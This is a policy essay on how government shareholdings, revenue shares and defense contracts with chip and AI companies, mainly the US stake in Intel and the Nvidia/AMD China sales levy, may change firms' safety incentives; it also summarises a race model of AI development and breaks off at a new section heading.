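# Government equity stakes and contracts in AI firms and their effect on safety incentives

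## How governments become owners and customers of AI companies

Governments have long taxed technology companies, regulated them and bought their products, and since 2025 several have also become shareholders in the companies behind artificial intelligence. So far they have mostly bought into chipmakers. President Trump has reportedly discussed taking stakes in the frontier labs, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that train the most capable general-purpose models. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, tracks US deals that involve ownership, and its *Washington's Growing Portfolio* puts the total at $26.7 billion across thirty deals announced since January 2025. The largest is a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. Elsewhere, Japan's government is the top shareholder of the chipmaker Rapidus, and Britain launched a £500 million fund for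 domestic AI start-ups in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

Governments are also becoming large customers of AI companies. The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) has contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

People disagree about how government stakes and contracts affect safety incentives, the rewards and penalties that lead a developer to spend effort on safety, accept delay for it, or neglect it. A government with money in a company might watch it more closely or treat it more leniently.

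### What the government pays and what it can demand

An equity stake is ownership of part of a company's shares. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* explains that a government with 10 percent of the shares owns 10 percent of the company and has a matching claim on its profits and assets. Its say in the company's decisions depends on the terms of the stake. Ordinary shares usually carry votes, but a buyer can agree to give them up. A stake is passive if its holder has no board seat and has agreed to limits on how it votes, as with the US government's stake in Intel.

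Japan's arrangement with Rapidus is more flexible, because the state's small voting share can grow sharply in a crisis. The state invested 100 billion yen in February 2026 and took 11.5 percent of the votes, as industry minister Ryosei Akazawa confirmed in METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026). Jiji Press' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds* (2026) reported that this share can rise to 40 percent if the company's management worsens, or up to 60 percent once the government invests another 150 billion yen. The government invested that sum in June, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Invests More in Chipmaker Rapidus* (2026).

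A golden share is a small shareholding with special rights, such as a veto or a board seat. The government may pay nothing for it. Japan has one in Rapidus. The United States got its first in 2025, when President Trump made it a condition of letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel. The Harvard Law Review sets out the terms in *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*. The government appoints one director and can veto cutting Nippon's promised $11 billion of investment, moving the headquarters, transferring jobs abroad, buying competitors, and closing or idling plants. These rights never expire. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) stated that he holds the share himself and named a Commerce Department lawyer to the board.

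A warrant is an option to buy shares later at a fixed price. It costs the government little at the start and carries no vote until the government uses it. CFR's *How the Government Invests* describes one that lets the Pentagon buy a further 3.75 percent of Trilogy Metals, a mining company, for a cent a share at any time in ten years. The government got more from the nuclear company Westinghouse, where it has a five-year option on 20 percent of the firm and can force it to sell shares to the public once its value passes $30 billion. Defenders of warrants usually argue that they are fair to taxpayers, because a lender to a risky company can lose everything but can earn only interest. Datta's *Evaluating a new tool* recounts that Congress attached warrants to its 1980 rescue of the carmaker Chrysler, and that the government made about $300 million on them. But the holder of a warrant gains only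 when the share price goes above the fixed price, so a warrant gives the government a financial interest in little besides growth.

Under a revenue share, the company pays the government a fixed part of its income from certain sales. Nvidia and AMD, which design AI chips, agreed to pay the US government part of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for permission to make those sales. The payment gives officials no board seat or vote, but they have power over the company because they can refuse or withdraw its export license.

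A government can write conditions into a purchase contract, but some contracts bind the buyer more tightly than the seller. For example, the Pentagon must buy every magnet from a new plant of the rare-earth company MP Materials for ten years, above a guaranteed minimum price. Contracts for AI models also raise the question of who decides how the customer may use the model. Developers set usage policies that limit what people may use their models for, but a government may insist on a contract that allows "any lawful use" instead.

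Pre-release testing is the loosest tie between governments and AI companies, and often involves no payment. The developer lets a government body test a model before the public can use it. In the United States, that body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. If the arrangement is voluntary, officials can report their findings and ask for fixes, but they need some other legal power to hold the model back.

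The price of a stake is a poor predictor of how much control it gives the government. The U.S. government paid nothing for its share in U.S. Steel and got a list of vetoes, but it paid Intel $8.9 billion without getting a board seat.

### Three things people mean by safety

"Safety" has three meanings in this debate, and people switch between them. One is preventing accidents and misuse by powerful models, as when a lab delays a release for a month because testers got the model to help design a biological weapon. Another is limiting military and surveillance use, as when a usage policy forbids an army from letting the model pick targets without human approval.

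The other meaning is keeping technology from rivals, mainly through export controls, which require a government license to sell certain technology abroad. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, described an unusual case. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two of its models from any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers in response, and the department lifted the order on June 30.

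A single tie between a government and an AI company can improve safety in one sense and reduce it in another, so a claim that a deal made a company "safer" means little unless it specifies the sense. Suppose a lab signs a defense contract that requires guarded servers and background checks for staff, and that also grants any lawful use. The security requirements make it harder for foreign spies to steal the model, but the lab loses its right to refuse a surveillance project. The effect on accidents depends on whether the military version keeps the full safety stack (the technical safeguards around a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filters called classifiers, and monitoring), which outsiders may never learn. A revenue share on chip exports pays the government each time a restricted technology goes to a rival, but has no direct bearing on how carefully anyone trains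 a model.

### Does partnership strengthen oversight or weaken it?

The hopeful hypothesis is that a government can learn more about an AI company, and influence it more, as an owner or customer than as an outside regulator. Suppose a lab finishes a model that is very good at finding flaws in banking software. A regulator learns of it when a law requires the company to report it or when the press covers it. A government with a director on the board could learn of it at the next meeting, and one that tests models before release could discover it directly. If the government holds votes or a veto, it can act on what it learns. As a customer, it can require safety tests or incident reports by contract without waiting for new legislation, and it can stop buying if the company refuses.

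*White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, in the Harvard Law Review, makes a general case of this type for golden shares. A government is normally a company's customer or regulator, and the two may want different things. A golden share obliges the company to act with some loyalty to the government as a stockholder. It also replaces fixed rules with decisions made at the time, after the company has proposed a step and argued for it to officials. That flexibility would be very useful in AI, where a rule written for one generation of models may fit the next one badly.

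Some evidence suggests that such rights work. In September 2025 U.S. Steel announced that it would stop processing steel at its Granite City plant in Illinois, where 800 jobs were at stake, and then reversed the decision. Transport Topics quoted the White House as saying that the threat of the golden share had been enough. But the government was protecting jobs in that case, while its legal ground for taking the share was national security. Datta calls the restrictions on investment and jobs "at best, of questionable relevance" to national security. A government with a veto over an AI company would likewise use it for whatever it wanted at the time, which might be a faster release.

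The first reason for the pessimistic hypothesis is financial. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* calculates that 2 percent of a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion, and infers that the government would have a financial incentive to help AI companies grow. If a safety rule delayed a product and cut the company's value by a tenth, the government's stake would lose $6 billion. Officials could plausibly think this way. Sandler writes in *State Capitalism in America* that the US departments taking stakes in 2025 promised to use state power to raise the value of their investments.

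The stronger concern about government stakes is favoritism and embarrassment, not money. The federal government already takes 21 percent of corporate profits in tax, a bigger claim on AI's success than any stake of 2 or 5 percent, and nobody concludes from this that it cannot regulate. Sixty billion dollars is also less than 1 percent of what it spends in a year. But tax gives the government an interest in all companies at once, while a stake gives it an interest in one company over its competitors. Voters can also blame the government when its investment fails. CSIS recalls how Republicans used the collapse of Solyndra, a company with a federal loan guarantee, against the Obama administration, while ignoring the success of the loan guarantees to Tesla under the same program. Akazawa told reporters that Rapidus "cannot afford to fail", and a minister who has said so in public will find it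 hard to let an inspector stop the production line.

Companies may seek a government stake for protection. On the CFR podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, host Rebecca Patterson recalled that Jonathan Hillman, who runs CFR's list of deals, had likened a government stake in an AI firm to political insurance. Datta adds that once one company has a government shareholder, its competitors may want one too, even if they don't need the capital.

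A government can depend on an AI company without owning shares in it. Once an agency has built its planning or intelligence work around one model, its threat to stop buying is weaker because stopping would also hurt the agency. Secrecy makes this problem worse because the public knows only the terms that the parties chose to announce. Defense contracts may be classified, and the law keeps national-security agreements like the one with U.S. Steel confidential. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, found no consolidated ledger of the US holdings and no securities filings for the stakes in privately held companies. Fear that a rival state will get ahead also makes any delay look like an advantage for that rival.

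The two hypotheses are surprisingly compatible. Most of the hopeful mechanisms give a government more information and more ways to influence companies, while most of the pessimistic ones affect its motives. A partnership could easily give officials excellent information about a dangerous model and a strong reason to release it anyway.

### One government as owner, customer and regulator

The conflict of interest is easiest to see in the US Commerce Department, which announced seventeen of the thirty deals on CFR's list. The department also issues export licenses for chips, houses the body that tests AI models, and gave Anthropic the order of June 2026. As a regulator, it sometimes has to make a company sell less, even though it gains as an owner when the company sells more.

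Datta gives the hypothetical example of Intel one day designing a leading-edge chip. The government's interest as a shareholder would favor exporting it to China, despite a long-standing bipartisan agreement in Congress to limit such exports. CSIS raises the same conflict from the perspective of Intel's competitors, since the government would be writing export rules for the whole industry while owning part of one firm. A government that is a customer instead wants the product soon and with few restrictions, and would rather not see its supplier in court.

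States have owned banks, carmakers and oil companies while continuing to regulate them. scenarica's newsletter essay *The Shareholder's Brake* argues that AI is a harder case, because a bank's owner and regulator both want it solvent, while an AI company's owner and regulator may want different things. This overstates the agreement in banking, where regulators often demand larger reserves than shareholders like. But the conflict is greater for AI, because safety work on a frontier model can delay a product and reduce sales now, while much of the harm from a failure would fall on people who own no shares.

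A government cannot ignore harm to the public as easily as a private investor can, because it pays for the emergency response and answers to the victims at elections. A state that took this into account would be a more cautious shareholder than a pension fund. Whether it does depends on who in government manages the shares and over what period officials judge their performance.

Most proposed remedies try to separate the government's roles. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End* calls for institutional firewalls and a hard rule that a public stake brings no antitrust immunity, liability waiver, procurement preference or protection from model-safety regulation. Datta wants the government to set in advance when it will sell its stake and to make the sale as automatic as possible, so that no official has to decide whether to keep a profitable holding. The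 2008 bank rescue had a special inspector general, a congressional oversight panel and regular audits, but Roytburg points out that the present US portfolio has none of these. Buying stakes in AI labs could add to the problem. According to American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*, it would be the first time Washington took direct stakes in an industry's most dominant firms, and the government could end up shielding them from newcomers.

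### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a well-known mathematical model of the fear of falling behind, in which *n* teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

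A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners, so a team gains little by cutting corners when *μ* is large.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Start with teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it on average and a rival's equally careful win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the prize for winning instead of losing is *se*. The price is that the team would have won anyway with probability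 1/*n*, and in that case it now runs *ε* more risk. Gain and loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), falling to zero once *μ* is as large as *en*. With *μ* = 1 the formula gives:

| | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 0% |
| Five teams | 80% | 60% |

More teams, more hostility and more information all generally raise the danger. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, the risk is zero when neither team knows any capabilities, about 33 percent when each knows only its own, and about 42 percent when both know both. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions. But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when hostility is low and skill counts for little, and adding teams can lower the risk when skill counts for a lot and teams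 know only their own capability.

The model includes no government, but state backing could change its inputs. A state that merges its labs into one national champion, a company it supports as the country's leading firm in a strategic industry, lowers *n* at home. If a dozen states each decide they need a champion, *n* rises worldwide. Enmity could also rise or fall. Two American labs may dislike each other, but each would presumably prefer the other's success to a catastrophe. If labs are tied to governments that see each other as military threats, *e* between an American and a Chinese lab may approach 1. When official test results are published, every lab learns where it stands. In this model that mostly makes things worse, because nobody in it can use the results to stop a dangerous release.

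That omission is one of several reasons to treat the percentages as illustrations. Armstrong and colleagues note that the model could give each pair of teams its own level of enmity, make knowledge of capabilities imprecise, or let the race unfold over time. The results also depend heavily on the assumption that more safety always means less speed. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that developers may need some safety for their systems to work in the real world, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. If customers reject unreliable products, some safety work helps a team win. This objection is stronger for everyday reliability than for rare disasters, which a customer may never encounter before buying.

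### What would count as evidence

Three kinds of event can help decide between the hypotheses. The most visible is a change in a company's policy. If a lab adds a safety test or postpones a release because a government customer asked it to, that is evidence for the hopeful view. If it deletes a limit on surveillance to win a contract, that is evidence for the pessimistic view about military and surveillance use, but not yet about accidents.

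Rule changes are evidence of whether a government's stake in a company affects how it regulates that company. A government that buys shares in a chipmaker and then loosens export controls on its products appears to be protecting its investment. If it instead tightens a rule even though this reduces the value of its shares, it shows that it can still put regulation ahead of its financial interest.

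Unequal enforcement is probably the most telling sign, since the rule is the same and only the companies differ. If two labs break the same reporting duty and the regulator fines only the one in which the state has no shares, the state's stake in the other is the obvious possible explanation. A government can also use a rule against a company that refuses its terms, which gives every other lab reason to fear the consequences of having no partnership.

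The timing of a change in a company's safety policy is, by itself, weak evidence that a government stake or contract caused it. Governments tend to pick companies they already like, and companies that want government work may have relaxed their policies before anyone offered a contract. Companies also change their policies because of competition. The best comparison is with a similar company that had no government stake or contract over the same months, and the best direct evidence is a contract clause, a filing or an official's own explanation of a decision.

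## The US government's 10% stake in Intel

Intel makes processors for personal computers and data centers. In 2025 it was losing money and had little part in the AI chip boom, but it was the only major company producing advanced chips at scale inside the United States, according to Fortune (2025). That August the Commerce Department agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in the company. The government paid with money it had already awarded to Intel, mostly under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories.

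### From a demand to resign to a shareholding

On August 7, 2025, President Trump posted that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, was "highly CONFLICTED and must resign, immediately." Tan had held the job for less than five months. Trump did not explain the conflict, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Urges Intel CEO to Step Down, Calling Him ‘Conflicted’* (2025). The background was Tan's career as a technology investor with ties to China. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump accuses Intel CEO of being ‘highly conflicted,’ demands resignation*, connects the post to Republican senator Tom Cotton, who had drawn attention to reporting on those ties.

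Four days later Tan went to the Oval Office, where Trump questioned him about his plans to turn Intel around, Calcalist reported. On August 22 Trump told reporters that he had asked for 10 percent of the company, and that Tan "walked in wanting to keep his job" and "ended up giving us $10 billion" (Michigan Public, *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says*, 2025).

*‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a WIRED report on court documents from a shareholder lawsuit, which describe the pressure in more detail. David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, told Intel's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to Intel's notes of the call. According to a summary for the directors, he accepted that they could refuse but added that "rejection will have consequences" he could not predict. He also urged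 the company to consider how useful the administration's support could be, for example in winning over customers. The board's minutes describe the proposed economic terms as unattractive in their current form, but the directors approved the deal two days later.

Intel shareholder Richard Paisner alleges that the board gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the company negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. A judge is due to hear the case on December 10, 2026. Both accounts could be partly right, since a company can win faster payment and still have no real choice about the deal. Reuters' *Intel warns US stake could hurt international sales, future grants* (2025) reported that Tan said in a Commerce Department video that he did not need the grant. If he meant it, a shortage of cash does not explain why Intel agreed.

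Trump's complaint about Tan concerned China, so it relates to safety in the sense of keeping technology from rivals. The terms Intel published include nothing about Tan's investments, and he kept his job. Perhaps his answers in the Oval Office satisfied the president, but the objection disappeared once the government got shares, which is some evidence against the idea that ownership makes officials more vigilant.

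### The terms

The government agreed to pay Intel $8.87 billion for up to 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, at $20.47 each. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), about $5.7 billion of this was the unpaid remainder of Intel's main CHIPS Act grants, which the Commerce Department agreed to release early in exchange for 274.6 million shares. The other $3.2 billion is for Secure Enclave, a program to supply secure chips to the Pentagon. Intel receives that money only as it does the work, so the matching 158.7 million shares stay in escrow until each payment arrives. If the program ends with money unpaid, the government gets half of the remaining escrowed shares for nothing, and Intel cancels the other half.

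Intel said in its press release that the $8.9 billion came on top of $2.2 billion in earlier CHIPS grants, which explains why some press reports describe an $11 billion deal. The government bought the shares at a discount. Trump valued them at about $11 billion on the day the board approved the sale, roughly $2 billion more than Intel received.

The government also received warrants for another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. They expire after five years, and the government can use them only if Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its foundry, the business that manufactures chips for Intel and outside customers. At a share price of $60, the government would gain about $9.6 billion by using them, at the expense of the other shareholders. The warrants therefore penalize Intel for selling its factories, more heavily as the share price rises. Apart from Secure Enclave, they are the only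 published term that directly protects chipmaking, but they do not require the factories to be in the United States.

The government has no board seat and must vote its shares as Intel's board recommends, unless that would conflict with the law. It may vote as it likes on anything that would break the agreement or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the US government. It could not sell any shares for a year, and it can now sell them only through offerings spread widely among investors.

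In return, Commerce released Intel from most of its old obligations. It agreed to treat the company's duties under the main grant agreement as discharged, as far as the law allows, and Intel (2025) reported signing an amendment to that effect on August 27. The government gained a large claim on Intel's value but gave up contract terms it could have enforced, so officials can probably demand less of the company than before.

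### A paper gain of $17 billion

Intel's share price rose sevenfold and then lost more than half its value. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, follows the stake from the record close in June 2026 to early November. Bannon (2026), in *Intel (NASDAQ:INTC) Shares Climb 3.9%*, gives a price for September, and Moadel (2026), in *Intel Is Down 58% From Its 52-Week High*, gives one for December. Multiplying each price by 433.3 million shares and subtracting the $8.87 billion cost gives the paper gain:

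| Date | Share price | Value of stake | Paper gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 22, 2026 | $140.94 | $61.1 billion | $52.2 billion |
| September 24, 2026 | $127.39 | $55.2 billion | $46.3 billion |
| November 6, 2026 | $56.28 | $24.4 billion | $15.5 billion |
| December 2, 2026 | $59.68 | $25.9 billion | $17.0 billion |

These figures include the shares in escrow. Without them, the gain in December was about $10.7 billion.

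Trump told CNBC on July 2, "I think we made 60 or $70 billion in eight months," and he was still citing about $60 billion in September. A gain of $60 billion would require a share price of about $159, which Intel has never reached. His figure is close to the value of the whole stake at its peak, so he may have been counting the shares as free. On the day of the deal, he had said the United States paid nothing for them. If it did pay nothing, Intel gave up a tenth of the company and received nothing in return, which is roughly Paisner's complaint.

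The government could not have sold at the peak because the ban on sales lasted until late August. It could have sold in September, but offering several hundred million shares would probably have lowered the price. On October 30 the shares fell nearly 30 percent, Intel's worst day in 52 years according to TechSpot's *Intel stock plunges nearly 30%, its worst day in 52 years* (2026). Phillips points out that Washington can hold its shares through such a drop because it paid for them with grants and does not need them to pay bills. It should therefore worry less than a private investor about a falling price, and be less tempted to bend a rule to stop the fall.

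The rise in the share price also led Intel to record a $12.5 billion loss in the second quarter of 2026, because the company must hand over the escrowed shares at $20 each however much they are worth (Intel, 2026). The loss involved no cash, but because of it Intel ended the quarter with a net loss of $11 billion despite an operating profit of $1.8 billion.

### Intel's warnings to its investors

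Intel warned that government ownership could expose it to foreign subsidy laws and other restrictions abroad. Sales outside the United States made up 76 percent of its 2024 revenue. It also said that other public bodies might convert their own grants to Intel into shares, or stop offering grants. The stake might also deter other companies from doing deals with Intel, the company said, partly because the government has power over the laws Intel must follow.

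Intel also warned that a court or Congress could later find the whole deal void. The Commerce Department can amend it without Intel's consent to comply with changes in federal law. No other agency has promised to support the deal or to refrain from challenging it, and Intel was unsure whether it could enforce the contract against the government. An AI lab that gave up shares in the hope of lighter regulation would face the same problem, since it would have the goodwill of only one department under one administration. In July 2026, Intel still listed the government's stake among its risks in its second-quarter results (2026).

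### What changed at Intel

Intel's fortunes improved greatly after the deal. Money from new investors helped it pay down $4.3 billion of debt in the third quarter of 2025, Manufacturing Dive reported. In December Nvidia completed a $5 billion purchase of Intel shares at $23.28 each. By May 2026 Apple and Tesla were showing interest in Intel's manufacturing, according to Bloomberg's *Intel CEO Who Won Over Trump and Musk Now Needs a Breakthrough* (2026). Moadel adds that Intel's custom chip business now brings in more than $5 billion a year, up from $200 million when Tan took over.

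The government's stake probably explains little of this. The Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to invest $2 billion on August 18, four days before the government agreed to invest (Intel, 2025), although the press was already discussing a possible federal stake. Demand for AI also lifted the whole industry. The chip designers Arm and Marvell, in which the US government has no comparable stake, also reached record share prices in June 2026. By early November, Arm had fallen 60 percent, Marvell 55 percent and Intel 60 percent. If investors expected the government to protect Intel, that expectation did not prevent its shares from falling with other chip stocks.

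Official help in finding customers is harder to rule out. Shapiro's remark suggests that at least one official saw the government's support as a way to bring in orders. But the remark was an inducement to Intel, the seller, and does not show that anyone told a buyer to choose Intel. Officials may never need to, because a company that wants a tariff exemption or an export license can work out for itself that ordering from Intel would please the White House.

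The stake shows less sign of affecting security rules. The published terms include no promise of easier export licenses for Intel and no exemption from rules on the factory machines it buys. The best-known export decision of that August, the revenue share on chip sales to China, applied to Nvidia and AMD, two of Intel's competitors.

One episode fits the hopeful view. On December 2, 2026, Intel's shares fell 5 percent in early trading as chip stocks dropped on reports of a Justice Department subpoena to Nvidia and of chip smuggling in China. The fall cut the value of the government's stake by about $1.4 billion. But the Justice Department does not manage the shares, and its lawyers had little reason to think about Intel's price. A tougher test would be whether the Commerce Department would tighten a rule that hurts Intel.

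The stake has also left Intel largely free to run its business. Its workforce fell from 101,400 to 82,300 in the year to June 2026, with about 3,000 of the departures due to the sale of a subsidiary. In April 2026 it bought back the 49 percent of its Irish chipmaking venture that it did not own. U.S. Steel has much less freedom under the government's golden share.

### The rest of the portfolio

Intel accounts for about a third of the $26.7 billion in federal deals listed by the Council on Foreign Relations. Several of the others involve minerals and energy, including the Pentagon's purchase of $400 million of preferred shares in MP Materials. In May 2026 the administration added roughly $2 billion for nine quantum-computing companies, an average of about $220 million each. Spreading the money across nine competitors gives officials less reason to favor any one of them, but it also gives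 them a reason to favor those nine over other quantum-computing companies.

### Arguments for and against government shareholding

Defenders of the Intel deal argue that it is fairer to taxpayers and that the country needs a domestic supply of advanced chips. Under the original plan, the government would have given Intel the money and owned nothing, whereas it now has shares worth about $26 billion. Trump wanted to depend less on foreign factories so that the United States could keep its lead over China in AI, according to Fortune. The administration presented the stake as a matter of national security, according to Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US*. Private investors have no reason to pay for that security, so there is a fair argument that the government should.

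These two arguments conflict. A grant makes an American factory cheaper to build and run, but that discount disappears once the government takes shares of equal or greater value in return. Intel told investors that its business would no longer benefit from the lower operating costs that grants had made possible. A policy meant to cover the extra cost of building in America became a profitable purchase of shares, with few conditions on construction. Defenders can reply that a failing Intel would build nothing, and that the government's support may have reassured investors. That is plausible for August 2025, although Tan's remark about not needing the grant weakens the argument.

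Critics object most strongly to the politics of the deal. Intel had won its grants under a law passed by Congress, but it had to give up shares to get the rest of the money. The administration that took the shares had just demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive. Any company with a federal grant, a pending merger or a license application could conclude that it might face similar demands. The government may earn more from each company, but companies will trust its promises less, and the next subsidy program may have to be larger to persuade them to build.

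Favoritism is the other main worry. Suppose a phone company can have its chips made by Intel or by a better foreign manufacturer with a plant in Arizona. If it picks Intel to stay on good terms with the White House, its phones get worse, the better plant loses a customer, and the public never learns why. Most favors would come from decisions made inside the government. The voting agreement, which defenders can cite as a safeguard, keeps officials out of Intel's boardroom but does not cover those decisions.

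### The same terms at an AI lab

The Intel deal is a model for how a passive government stake in an AI lab might work, which matters now that OpenAI has offered the government a 5 percent stake. It cannot show whether a government shareholder makes an AI developer more careful, because Intel does not train frontier models and the published terms do not cover accidents, misuse or surveillance.

If shareholders of a publicly traded AI lab proposed independent safety tests before every release, and the board opposed them because of the delay, a government holding shares on Intel's terms would have to vote against the tests unless a law required otherwise. If the government held 9.9 percent of the votes and everyone voted, supporters would need about 55.5 percent of the remaining votes to win, instead of 50 percent. But if the board proposed to stop selling to the Pentagon, the government could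 vote against the board, because the change would damage its relationship with the lab. A passive stake on these terms would strengthen management against shareholders who want more caution, while leaving the government free to defend its own contracts.

The government had the most power over Intel before it owned any shares, when it controlled billions of dollars that Intel was expecting and could hint at harsher treatment. It used that power to get the shares. The published terms of the deal add no security requirements beyond those already in the Secure Enclave program. Officials could put similar pressure on any AI lab that depends on them for contracts, export licenses or permission to release a model, whether or not the government owns part of it. The effect on safety would depend on what officials asked for.

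## Washington's share of Nvidia and AMD sales to China

In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government a share of their revenue from chip sales to China. The government therefore has a financial interest in those sales, although it owns no shares in either company.

### From a ban to a 25 percent charge

Training a frontier model can take tens of thousands of advanced chips running for months, so a country that cannot buy them will struggle to keep up. The United States began restricting sales of these chips to China in 2022 and later tightened the rules. It wants to keep its edge over China in AI (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Officials also feared that the Chinese military would use the chips.

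Nvidia responded by designing a weaker chip for China, the H20, which it could sell without a license. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter to April 27, 2025. But on April 9 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license too, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and supply orders it could no longer use.

The government reversed its position within months, announcing in August that Nvidia could sell the H20, and AMD its comparable MI308, to approved Chinese buyers if the companies gave the government 15 percent of the proceeds. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors that officials had expressed an "expectation" of receiving the money but had not published a regulation requiring it, according to Fortune (2025).

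In December, after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200 to China, this time for a 25 percent share of the sales. This was a much larger concession because, by Nvidia's specifications, the H200 can do almost seven times as many calculations per second as the H20 at the precision commonly used for training. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

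The Commerce Department put the new policy into its rules on January 13, 2026, promising to consider applications for the H200 or AMD's MI325X case by case. Under the conditions listed in Particle.news' *U.S. Imposes 25% Tariff and U.S. Testing Route*, a laboratory must test every chip, buyers must have security procedures and promise not to use the chips for military purposes, and China must receive less than half the volume that Nvidia sells to American customers.

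The next day Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on these chips. It applies when they enter the United States on their way to a customer abroad, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips shipped straight to China would not be subject to the tariff. The licenses prevent this by requiring an inspection inside the United States. Nvidia pays the tariff when the chips arrive and can then send them on to China.

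### What Nvidia has sold

Sales started slowly. Nvidia received its first H200 license in February 2026, and by May the Commerce Department had cleared more than ten Chinese companies to buy the chips. MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026) reported that Beijing had still not approved the imports. Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 25. On November 17 Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

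The table multiplies Nvidia's licensed sales by the government's rate. The H20 figure comes from Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. For the quarter to July, Nvidia (2026) reported only that these shipments made up less than 1 percent of its $89 billion in data-center revenue.

| Period | Rate | Licensed sales | Government's share |
|---|---|---|---|
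| August 2025 to January 2026 | 15% | about $60 million | $9 million, if collected |
| Quarter to July 26, 2026 | 25% | under $890 million | under $223 million |
| Quarter to October 25, 2026 | 25% | $2.4 billion | $600 million |

The total is at most about $830 million, plus whatever AMD has paid. The true figure may be lower, because customs officers charge the tariff on a chip's declared import value, which can be less than its final price.

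### What $1 billion of chips can do

If a Chinese company buys $1 billion of H200s at an assumed price of $30,000 each, the Treasury receives $250 million and the buyer gets about 33,000 chips. Each chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations per second at its peak. Training a model on all of them for 90 days at 40 percent of peak speed would take about 10²⁶ calculations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than that amount, so the buyer could train roughly one such model every three months.

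The tariff does little to discourage the purchase. Nvidia told investors that it had been unable to pass any of the cost on to customers, so China can buy as many chips as it could without the tariff, at the same price. Nvidia also still has a strong reason to sell them. If the H200 earns the company's average gross margin of 75 percent before the tariff, these chips cost $250 million to make, and Nvidia keeps $500 million after paying the government.

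### Is the payment legal?

The US Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State." The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also bars the government from charging a fee for processing or considering an export license application. The August 2025 arrangement for a 15 percent share was open to legal challenge on both grounds, and Nvidia warned investors that it could lead to litigation.

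The government could have called the payment a fee for its services, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *United States v. U.S. Shoe Corp.* (1998). It struck down a harbor charge on exporters because the charge depended on the value of the cargo rather than on how much the exporter used the harbor. A percentage of chip revenue has the same defect. A better defense would be that chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China never leave "any State," but that would not avoid the ban on license fees.

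The tariff is the government's answer to both objections. By bringing the chips through the United States, the government can treat its share as a charge on imports, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Stocktwits' *Nvidia's China Shipments Hit New Hurdle As US Imposes Security Review*. Trump relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on imports that threaten national security. Officials can also argue that a tariff is separate from the license application.

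Critics can reply that this is effectively an export tax, since the 25 percent tariff applies to an H200 bound for China but not to an identical chip bound for a data center in Texas. The chips meant for China enter the United States only because the license requires it, which makes it odd to treat their import as a security threat. Still, courts have usually deferred to presidents on Section 232, and they may never hear this case because Nvidia and AMD, which have the clearest grounds to sue, want the licenses.

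### Critics in Washington and reluctance in Beijing

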